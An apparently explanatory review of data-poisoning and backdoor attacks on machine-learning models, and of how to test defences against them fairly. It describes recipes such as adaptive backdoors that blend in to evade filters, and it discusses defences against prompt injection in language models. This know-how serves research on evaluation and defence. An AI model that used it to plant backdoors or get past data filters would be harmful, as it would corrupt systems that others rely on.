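The company can apply this guarantee by counting the votes of the filters it already has, even if some are poisoned. With a lead of 20 votes, any training set within nine additions or deletions of the current one would give the same answer. That includes the clean set if the attacker added no more than nine messages. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and designs his poison for one particular e-mail. Unlike Sever's theorem, the proof needs no conditions on how the genuine data varies. It does require reproducible training, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds.

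*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained without poison. The defender can count the models' votes on an input with a trigger as for any other input.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table's last column gives the number of added or deleted images at which half the test images are still certain to get the correct label.

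| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Voting works well on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70% accuracy, compared with more than 92% for the different network that Tran and colleagues trained on all the data. Nine images are also less than 0.02% of the training set. Using more models weakened the guarantee, because each model became so inaccurate that the winner's lead shrank. The backdoor attacks described above used at least 62 poisoned images and often hundreds. Voting might still stop some of them, but the guarantee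 with 50 models can never cover more than 25 changes.

The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models in a planned pattern. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition voting with the learning method that needs the fewest examples is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The most promising improvement would then be models that learn more from less data.

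### Why a filter needs assumptions about the attacker

Partition voting doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can identify them from the data alone, because a trigger is a feature like any other. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. An unpoisoned dataset could look the same if many of its cats happened to wear hats. Some triggers already exist in unpoisoned data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to classify it as a deer.

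A defence that deletes examples must assume something about the poison or the genuine data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by these assumptions.

| Defence | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and SPECTRE | Poisoned and genuine examples have different internal features | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| Searches for small or simple triggers | The trigger has a limited size or a certain shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
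| Tests of whether examples help the model on clean data | Poison doesn't help | The poison is correctly labelled and so may help |
| Partition voting | Common features are enough to classify well | Accuracy depends on rare features |

Detection may still be possible despite this argument, because a defender may have information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each image. But the argument does mean that a filter's success against one kind of trigger is only weak evidence that it will work against another.

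Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's predictions on other examples that contain it. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could do better by using that feature instead.

To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, then deleted the 10% of images that seemed most likely to share the strongest feature. Across eight backdoor attacks, the retrained networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The assumption at first failed for one of the eight attacks, because half the dataset contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully and one more poisoned image made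 no difference. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead and deleting 20% of the images, but they found the problem by examining images they knew were poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

An older defence in the same tests, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, assumes that poison doesn't help the model on clean data. It did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests, but worse in the two that used a simpler kind of correctly labelled poison. In one of those two, the network correctly classified only 71% of images with the trigger, against 85% with the new method.

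## How much should the attacker know about the defence being tested?

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and other filters each rely on an assumption about the poison, so an attacker who knows which filter is in use can try to break that assumption. Researchers testing a defence must decide whether to give the attacker this knowledge, and their choice affects what they can conclude from the result.

### Three kinds of test

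In a transfer test, researchers design the poison to harm an undefended model and then check whether a defence stops it. In a stealth test, the attacker expects some defence but doesn't know which, so he also tries to make the poison look like normal data. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs the poison to get past a particular defence.

| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
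|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The defence fails even against attackers who ignore it | The defence stops attackers who ignore it, but small changes to the poison might be enough to evade it |
| Stealth | An attacker can get past the defence without knowing what it is | The defence may measure something that the attacker did not think to hide |
| Adaptive | The defence fails against an informed attacker | The defence may be strong, or the attack may be badly designed |

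The same poison can be used in more than one kind of test. The attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* were optimised to evade five filters, so they were adaptive against those filters, but running them against Sever was a transfer test.

Success in a transfer or stealth test is also better evidence of how useful an attack is in practice, because the attacker didn't need to know the defence being tested. Poison designed to evade one filter might fail against every other. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) chose a stealth test in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, partly so that they could use one attack against several very different defences.

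### Lessons from attacks on model inputs

Adaptive testing became standard in research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly by an attacker so that a trained model misclassifies them. Many early defences did well against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed for them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on poisoned document collections, reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods in this way. Athalye and colleagues later found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on hiding the gradients that attackers use to search for errors.

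Researchers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of them published with adaptive tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what the original papers had claimed.

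Researchers running those tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. In other cases, the attack maximised a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so it could have failed even if it found the maximum. One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the input then cause sudden jumps in the model's predictions, so a gradient-based attack has no useful direction to follow. This makes errors harder to find without necessarily reducing their number.

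Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the ones the 13 defences had already survived. But no single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

The same problem has since come up with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They point to similar failures among defences against poisoning and backdoors. They also argue that a test shouldn't restrict the attacker's computing power, because a defence that a cluster of ordinary hardware can break in a day isn't secure.

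### Who moves last

With adversarial examples, the defender has to commit to a model first, and the attacker can then study it and adapt. In poisoning, the attacker usually commits first. Once a company has collected a poisoned e-mail, the attacker can't revise it, but the company can still choose how to train on it, possibly with a method invented after the attacker wrote it.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies a case in which this order matters a great deal. The poisoner is someone who wants privacy, and the defender is a company that trains a facial recognition model on photographs collected from the web. Two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, let people slightly alter their photographs before posting them. A model trained on the altered photographs should then fail to recognise the same people in ordinary ones. Fawkes had more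 than 500,000 downloads.

The researchers describe this as a game with many rounds. In each round, users post new photographs, the company adds them to its collection, and either side may change its method. Faces change slowly, so if the company finds a training method that works on the early photographs, it can use those and ignore everything posted later. The user's alterations therefore have to work against every future model, because the company needs only one that resists the alterations it has already collected.

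The experiment used over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, a protection tool was applied to all of one celebrity's training photographs. A standard model then misidentified ordinary photographs of that person 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

Next, the researchers assumed that the company could run the public tools without knowing how they worked. The company ran them on photographs of half the celebrities and trained its model to recognise each person from both the original and the altered versions. Afterwards, the model's error for people who had used the tools was no higher than for anyone else. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the alterations are fixed, so the company doesn't have to prepare for an attacker who responds to the new model. A separate detector also found 99.8%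 of altered photographs, with almost no false alarms.

The company could even do nothing and wait for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that an updated version of Fawkes caused 100% error on the model it was designed against but failed against two newer ones, MagFace and an adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP. However, MagFace and CLIP both came out shortly before the updated Fawkes, so this result shows that the alterations didn't work on unfamiliar models, not that later progress defeated them. An experiment on ordinary image classification is stronger evidence for waiting. Alterations designed to fool the leading models of 2015 also worked on other models from that time but hardly affected much later ones, although these alterations were adversarial examples, not poison.

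Updating the tool doesn't help people who have already posted photographs. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes alterations and half the updated ones, the model that the update targeted had an error rate of only 6%. Even one unaltered photograph online considerably weakened the protection. The company could also avoid losing accuracy by using its most accurate model by default and the more robust one only when the first had low confidence.

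An adaptive test of poisoning may therefore give the attacker information that he couldn't have had when he made the poison. But a defender can't always rely on acting after the attacker. The company in these experiments had copies of the attack tools, which most defenders don't have. The users also needed protection for years, whereas a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid next week will have succeeded before anyone invents a better filter.

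An attacker may also be able to poison the data more than once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that when developers keep updating a model with new feedback, an attacker can watch how it behaves and adjust the next batch of poison. A company that retrains its spam filter every week gives the contractor this opportunity. According to the paper, no earlier certified defence was known to cover such attackers.

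### Backdoors designed to blend in

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned images have different internal features from genuine ones. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two backdoor attacks designed to break that assumption. The attacker alters a small part of the training data and has no control over training.

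An ordinary backdoor stands out because its trigger always comes with the attacker's label. Qi and colleagues made that link unreliable:

1. Add the trigger to images from every class.
2. Give some of these images the attacker's label and leave the others correctly labelled. The network now has to consider the rest of the image as well as the trigger.
3. Use weakened and varied versions of the trigger in the training data, and save the full trigger for the attack itself.

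The last step is necessary because the correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. A stronger trigger at test time makes up for much of this.

In the blended attack, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. The attacker splits it into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image at 15% opacity, then uses the complete picture at 20% opacity at test time. In the patch attack, each training image carries one of four semi-transparent patches, and the attacker uses two solid patches together at test time. In both attacks, the attacker added the trigger to 150 images and gave them the attacker's label. The attacker also added the trigger to correctly labelled images, 150 in the blended attack and 300 in the patch attack.

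Qi and colleagues ran these attacks and six older ones against four filters that examine internal features: spectral signatures, SPECTRE, Activation Clustering and SCAn. The last two look for separate clusters within a class. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after filtering and retraining.

| Defence | Six older attacks | Adaptive blended attack | Adaptive patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
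| None | 89.0–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.1–96.4% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 1.1–95.3% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.5–87.8% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 0.8–7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poison in every older attack, but only 6.9% in the adaptive blended attack and none in the patch attack. This is the most informative result in the table, because each of the other three filters had already failed against at least one older attack. For example, an ordinary blended trigger still worked 58.6% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures, almost as often as the adaptive version, so beating that filter in this setting didn't require an adaptive attack.

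Further tests on the blended attack show which parts of the design mattered. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison and the attack succeeded only 9% of the time. With those images but an ordinary trigger, SPECTRE removed 28% and the attack succeeded 33% of the time. Using less poison wasn't enough by itself. When an ordinary blended attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still found 84% of them.

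Hiding the poison also made the backdoor less reliable. On an undefended network, the blended attack succeeded 89% of the time with no correctly labelled images, 76.5% with 150 and 56.5% with 450. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect as the number of images with the attacker's label approached 1,000, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

Qi and colleagues targeted an assumption that several filters share, so one design worked against all four. Filters that don't rely on that assumption may still catch it. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) note that the adaptive blended attack is well hidden in a network's internal features but not in the images.

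### When researchers attack their own defence

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that such tests almost never happen. In these papers, the people who designed the defence usually design the attack too. They have little incentive to make the attack succeed, and they may miss the same weaknesses when attacking the defence as they did when designing it. Outsiders can find such weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they defeated 13 defences.

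In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested their own filter for poisoned training data in text summarisation. The attacker alters summaries in the training set, such as by reversing the tone of an article or changing a fact. The filter estimates how strongly each example influences the model, then flags those in the top 20% whose summaries look suspicious. In one adaptive test, the attacker spread the poison equally across examples of high, medium and low influence. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the share of the poison that the filter found (its recall) fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

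The researchers deserve credit for reporting this drop, but its true size is uncertain. The filter never checks the bottom 80% of examples, so it should miss most of the poison if the poison really were spread evenly. The ordinary results have a similar problem. For one model, only 86% of the tone-reversing poison was in the top 20%, but the reported recall was 93%. The recall figures may count only the poison that reached the second step, in which case they overstate how much the filter caught.

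Missing low-influence poison may not matter much, because it affects the model less. Thota and Nilizadeh adjusted the model to undo what it had learned from the suspicious examples they found. In their results, they report a recovery rate of 89.2% for the spread-out poison and 90.5% for ordinary poison, but in the introduction they give 78% to 82% for adaptive attacks, so it is unclear how well the model recovered. A second defence, which checks how a finished model reacts to small changes in an article's opening sentences, still detected the poisoned models.

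One way to check whether a failed adaptive attack was any good is to run it without the defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) did this for attacks on a document database that a language model consults. None of the adaptive attacks did better than the ordinary one, and one produced no poison for 40 of its 72 targets. Without this check, those 40 failures could have been mistaken for evidence that the defence worked.

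*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents an attack that passes this check. The defence relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, so the attacker tries to slow that learning. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time on an undefended network and 0% with the defence. The backdoor clearly worked, but these figures don't show whether the attacker slowed the learning enough to test the defence properly.

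A second check is therefore whether the attack changed what the defence measures. Qi and colleagues scored how clearly the poisoned and genuine features separated, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.26 for the ordinary blended attack and 0.11 for the adaptive one. If an attack had failed despite such a change, its failure would have been better evidence for the defence.

### Is full knowledge a fair assumption?

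It is also useful to test a defence against less informed attackers. A contractor who sends junk mail to a company usually can't see its filter, training data or settings, and may never find out whether the poison worked. Abad and colleagues describe attackers with even less control, such as someone who puts stickers on stop signs and hopes that a photograph of one ends up in a training set. A defence that stops these people is worth having even if an expert with full knowledge could beat it.

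Adaptive tests also take a lot of effort and computing, because researchers need to understand each defence well enough to design an attack for it, and in poisoning they may have to train a new model to test each attempt. The results are hard to compare. If one defence is tested with a strong attack and another with a weak one, their error rates don't show which defence is better. Nasr and colleagues warn that the scores from their tests of 12 defences aren't necessarily comparable, partly because they followed each original paper's procedure.

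The main reply is that secrecy is weak protection. Computer security experts have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same reason for testing the defences of Google's Gemini models adaptively. *TriShieldRAG* describes a defence that failed against an attacker who had read its specification. A company that uses a published defence can't expect its design to stay secret, and about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed came with source code.

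The attacks that got past all five one-pass filters showed that the attacker also doesn't need to know exactly which defence he faces. A safer secret is a random choice that the defender makes anew each time he trains the model, as in adversarial training against poison, because an attacker can't learn it from the paper or the code.

How much the attacker should know depends on the claim being tested. If researchers claim that a defence stops every attacker who controls 3% of the data, they need strong adaptive tests or a proof. If they claim that a new attack threatens systems whose defences the attacker can't identify, they need to show that it works without knowledge of the defence. Poison tailored to a single old filter can show that the filter is weak, but not that the attack works against unknown defences.

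## How far do results depend on the test conditions?

The same attack can produce very different results even when the attacker has the same knowledge, because success also depends on the network, how the victim trains it, how much data there is and which target the attacker picks. Papers on poisoning differ in all of these, so differences in their success rates may reflect the test conditions more than the attacks.

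### Four attacks, one change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reran four published attacks on CIFAR-10 in close to their original settings. Feature collision and convex polytope are targeted attacks. The hidden-trigger backdoor and the clean-label backdoor are clean-label attacks. The clean-label backdoor alters images to make their usual features harder to learn from, then adds a patch. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, running 100 trials for each figure below.

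| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training, with randomly flipped and cropped images | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, a widely used network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Small pixel changes only | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network first trained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
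| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The results for convex polytope on ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor on an unknown network match the first row because the original tests of these attacks already met those conditions. Most of the changes made the test more realistic, and each attack lost most of its success under at least one of them. Different changes weakened different attacks. Changing the network made feature collision largely ineffective but hardly affected the clean-label backdoor. Limiting how much the pixels could change made both of these attacks largely ineffective, while convex polytope worked almost as well as before.

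The limit on pixel changes matters because all four attacks are claimed to produce natural-looking images. The original feature-collision attack had no hard limit, and in one example it made a cat unrecognisable. When the researchers allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, the attack mostly stopped working. The choice of patch also matters. Shrinking the hidden-trigger attack's patch from 8×8 pixels to 3×3 cut its success rate from 69% to 20%. Replacing the clean-label backdoor's patch with the hidden-trigger patch, at the same size, cut the backdoor's success rate from 86% to 2%.

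Even the poison fraction, ε, was a poor basis for comparing attacks. The researchers kept it at 1% and increased the size of the dataset. Convex polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same increase. Two papers could therefore test both attacks at "1% poison" and reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger.

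The original papers also ran few trials, only ten in one case, and some always attacked the same pair of classes, such as planes and frogs. They also assumed that the attacker had the exact target image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target left to right, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. A contractor trying to block a rival's bid has a similar problem, because he can guess roughly what the bid will say but not its exact wording.

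### A common protocol

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark, first released in 2020 and published in 2021, which applies the same rules to every attack. Each attack can change a colour value by at most 8 steps, and a fixed random seed gives every attack the same targets and the same images to alter. In the fine-tuning test, the victim takes a network already trained on other images, freezes it, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a new network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Similar tests use TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 kinds of object. The benchmark also includes two newer attacks, Witches' Brew (the gradient-matching attack described earlier) and Bullseye Polytope.

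| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, fine-tuning | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | 26% | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 1.0% | 3% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 2.7% | 3% | 0% |

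The fine-tuning columns assume that the attacker has the victim's frozen network. When he didn't, no attack succeeded more than 10.5% of the time.

The ranking of the attacks changes from column to column. Bullseye Polytope did best in both fine-tuning tests but almost never worked when training from scratch on CIFAR-10, where Witches' Brew was far ahead. Convex polytope beat feature collision in the first column and lost to it in the third. Their order also reversed with more poison. With 250 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test, feature collision reached 93% and convex polytope 49%. Witches' Brew ranged from 45% on ResNet-18 to 8% on VGG11, an older network.

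The lowest attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for networks trained from scratch may not be caused by poisoning at all. Two of the three networks in that test normally get 5% to 7% of images wrong, and each image has nine possible wrong labels. Without any attack, they would therefore give a random image one particular wrong label about 0.7% of the time, which is hardly different from a success rate of 1%.

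These results are a reason to be careful with comparisons, but they don't show that poisoning is harmless. Even under the stricter rules, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all 100 trials of one test.

### Easy targets and hard targets

The benchmark picks its targets at random and reports the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that this average doesn't show how much targets differ. They tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, poisoning 1% of the training data. For each image, they tried to make the model predict each of the nine wrong labels, with eight trials per label. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the 900 combinations of image and label, and in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

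The attack that scored 79% in Xu and colleagues' tests scored 45% in the 2021 benchmark, with the same kind of network and the same ε. The benchmark used random targets and trained for 200 passes through the data, while Xu and colleagues used planes as targets and trained for 40 passes. Neither paper shows how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Xu and colleagues propose four measures for predicting, without running an attack, how hard a target will be to poison. On each measure, a higher value predicts a harder target.

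| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) | Train many networks on clean data, check the target's label after every pass, and take the share of correct answers |
| Dominant prediction score (DPS) | Do the same, but take the share of the most common answer, right or wrong |
| Poisoning distance, δ | Find the smallest η for which the weights w − ηg give the target the attacker's label |
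| Budget bound, τ | Calculate the least poison that could make training stop at those altered weights |

In the third row, w is the clean network's weights and g is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. So δ measures how far the weights must move, by the most direct route, before the network gives the target that label. The formula for τ comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, the 2023 paper about which bad models an attacker can reach. EPA and DPS describe only the target, while δ and τ also depend on which wrong label the attacker wants.

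EPA assumes that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during ordinary training lies close to the boundary between two classes, so a little poison can push it across. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100 networks for 40 passes each, which gave 4,000 checks per image. They then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in every class. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the images rated hard to poison and 94% on those rated easy. A network's confidence at the end of training could not replace EPA. In one comparison, the network averaged more than 99.8% confidence on both groups of planes, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other.

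The gap between easy and hard images depends on the poisoning budget. With 1% poison, the attack worked on nearly all dog images, whatever their EPA (96% against 99%). With 0.1%, it worked on 26% of hard dog images and 66% of easy ones. In another test, ten easy images were about as vulnerable to 0.1% poison as ten hard ones were to 5%.

EPA is much less useful outside the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack worked on 66% of the supposedly hard targets and 25% of the easy ones. The researchers attribute this to the small number of images per class. Some easy targets are images that a network trained without poison already gets wrong. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations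 of target and label, that network already gave the attacker's label, and the researchers had to exclude these when testing δ and τ.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its success on the hardest targets. This suits an attacker who can't choose his target, such as the contractor, who needs to block one particular bid. It doesn't suit a test of a defence, because an attack that usually fails on its own makes any defence look good. Easy targets test a defence more rigorously. The most useful report would give results across the full range of target difficulty.

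### What defence papers test

Tests of defences vary just as much. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and recorded the conditions of each test. All but two of the papers appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. The other two describe popular defences and were published elsewhere.

A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are both small and easy, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The most common poison fractions were 1% and 5%, but the range ran from 0.5% to 20%. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Abad and colleagues also write that the vast majority of defences were tested only against attacks with false labels, but they give no count.

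They then ran 16 defences themselves, against five attacks on four types of network. The runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing. The table shows selected results with 1% poison, averaged over attacks and networks. Without poison or a defence, average accuracy was about 80% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
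|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 58% | 64% | 16% | 85% |
| Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a trained network | 65% | 33% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Meta-Sift, which looks for a clean subset of the data | 12% | 23% | 71% | 0.2% |
| AIBD, which treats backdoors like adversarial examples | 3% | 0.1% | did not finish | did not finish |

Neural Attention Distillation did better than Meta-Sift on CIFAR-100 but worse on ImageNet, so the choice between them would depend on which dataset was tested. AIBD almost eliminated the backdoor on CIFAR-100, but only because it destroyed the network. The amount of poison also mattered. With spectral signatures as the defence, attack success on CIFAR-100 rose from 41% with 0.5% poison to 95% with 20%.

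Some of these failures probably come from poor settings. Abad and colleagues used the defaults in each defence's published code and admit that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Meta-Sift, for example, is unlikely to be inherently worse on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which is a much harder dataset. The results still matter in practice, because a company that downloads the code would start from the same defaults.

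Abad and colleagues mainly recommend making tests more varied, rather than just adding more of them. They say researchers should include large and small datasets, unrelated types of network, and triggers hidden in different ways. They would also keep some simple attacks, because a defence that stops difficult attacks may still fail on simple ones. For example, the plainest patch attack still worked 94% of the time on CIFAR-100 against one clustering defence. They also want every paper to publish its code and its running time, which only about 5% of the papers reported, and they ask for more work on defences that act before or during training.

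### The controls a test needs

Varying the datasets and attacks does not rule out every mistake. To rule out the rest, researchers need to run the attack without the defence, run the defence without the attack, delete at random as many examples as the defence removes, repeat every run, and choose the settings without looking at the poison.

Ordinary attacks need the first control, a test on an undefended network, as much as adaptive attacks do. In Abad and colleagues' tests, Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on undefended MNIST networks, so any defence would have seemed to stop it. They left such cases out of their results, but found that many papers don't report how well the attack works on an undefended network.

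Running the defence on clean data shows how much it reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On clean CIFAR-100, Neural Attention Distillation reduced average accuracy from about 80% to 68%, and AIBD reduced it to less than 4%. This control can also expose a meaningless success rate. On ImageNet, Neural Attention Distillation had an "attack success rate" of 50% with no poison. Its accuracy was 0.1%, so the network was probably giving almost every image the same label, which was sometimes the attacker's target label. The 50% in the table above is therefore not evidence that a backdoor survived.

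Any defence that removes data needs random deletion as a control. Many attacks need a certain amount of poison to work, and a filter that deletes a fifth of the training set removes about a fifth of the poison even if it can't tell poisoned examples from clean ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a paper on poison that survives data filtering, deletes 10% of the examples at random as its control.

In this invented example, a contractor adds 100 poisoned messages to the company's 10,000 genuine ones. The company compares two filters over 1,000 attempted attacks, and an attack fails if the filter removes too many of the poisoned messages.

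| | Messages deleted | Bids blocked | Bids blocked after random deletion of as many messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Filter A | 2,000 | 33% | 32% |
| Filter B | 200 | 45% | 59% |

The last column shows that Filter B can recognise poison, while Filter A does no better than chance. Without that column, Filter A would look better, because it prevents nearly half of the successful attacks and Filter B prevents only a quarter. But the company could get the same protection as Filter A provides by deleting a fifth of its mail at random. Filter B might stop far more attacks if the company let it delete more.

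The number of repeats a test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over N independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/N). For an attack that works half the time, that is 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 with 100. Defences add their own variation. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. The repeats should also cover different targets, since 800 attacks on one plane would give a precise success rate for that plane but little information about other targets.

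The last control is the easiest to break by accident. If researchers try ten cut-offs and report the one that stopped the attack, they have used information that a real defender wouldn't have. They also do this when they give a filter the exact number of poisoned examples, as several tests in earlier sections did. Abad and colleagues found that most defences had settings chosen by experiment, with no clear method for choosing them on unfamiliar data. They recommend using default settings for every defence in a comparison, or spending the same effort on tuning each one. Another solution is to report results both with and without knowledge of the attack. *Phantom Transfer* tests defences in a basic setting, where the defender is looking for poison but knows neither the method nor the target, and in an "oracle" setting, where the defender knows both. The difference between the two results shows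 how much a defence depends on knowledge of the attack.

### Shared benchmarks

The 2021 benchmark is still in use; Xu and colleagues took their attacks from it for the September 2026 version of their paper. But the benchmark measures attacks only on undefended networks, so a high score doesn't show that an attack can get past a filter. It also covers only targeted and backdoor attacks on small photographs, which leaves out text, indiscriminate attacks and subpopulation attacks.

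BackdoorBench, a 2022 project, compares backdoor defences under standard settings. Abad and colleagues point out that it evaluated only 12 methods under a narrow range of threat models. They propose a public list of verified baseline results that every new paper would have to report, though this would work only if researchers agreed to maintain it. The list would also save a lot of computing. Their study used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer and covered fewer than a tenth of the defences in their review.

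## When is an older defence a fair baseline for a new attack?

Researchers usually show that a new attack is dangerous by running it against published defences, some of which may be many years old. In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran an attack on regression models against TRIM (2018), Sever (2019) and the much older Huber regression. In many of their tests, the model had a higher error with these defences than with no defence. Whether this shows that the attack is strong depends on why the defences failed.

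### An attack with a setting for stealth

The attacker looks for the poisoned points that maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × detectability.

Damage is the trained model's squared error on clean data, and detectability estimates how suspicious the poison would look to a defender. When α is 1, the attacker ignores detectability, and when it is 0.1, he gives up most of the damage to stay hidden. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar dilemma for image classifiers. If the poison is easy to detect, the developer may retrain or discard the model, but if the attacker weakens it to avoid detection, the developer may be able to repair the model with little loss of accuracy.

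TRIM and Sever delete points with large errors or gradients, so poison must lie fairly close to the clean model's predictions to escape them. But poison that matched those predictions exactly would do no harm. The researchers therefore drew two lines parallel to the clean regression line, σ above and σ below it, where σ is the typical size of a genuine error. They defined detectability as the product of the poison's average squared errors from the two lines. This product is zero when all the poison lies on one of the lines. Each poisoned point is then about as far from the clean predictions as a typical genuine point, but the poison still does harm because its points all pull the model in the same direction, while genuine errors go both ways and mostly cancel out.

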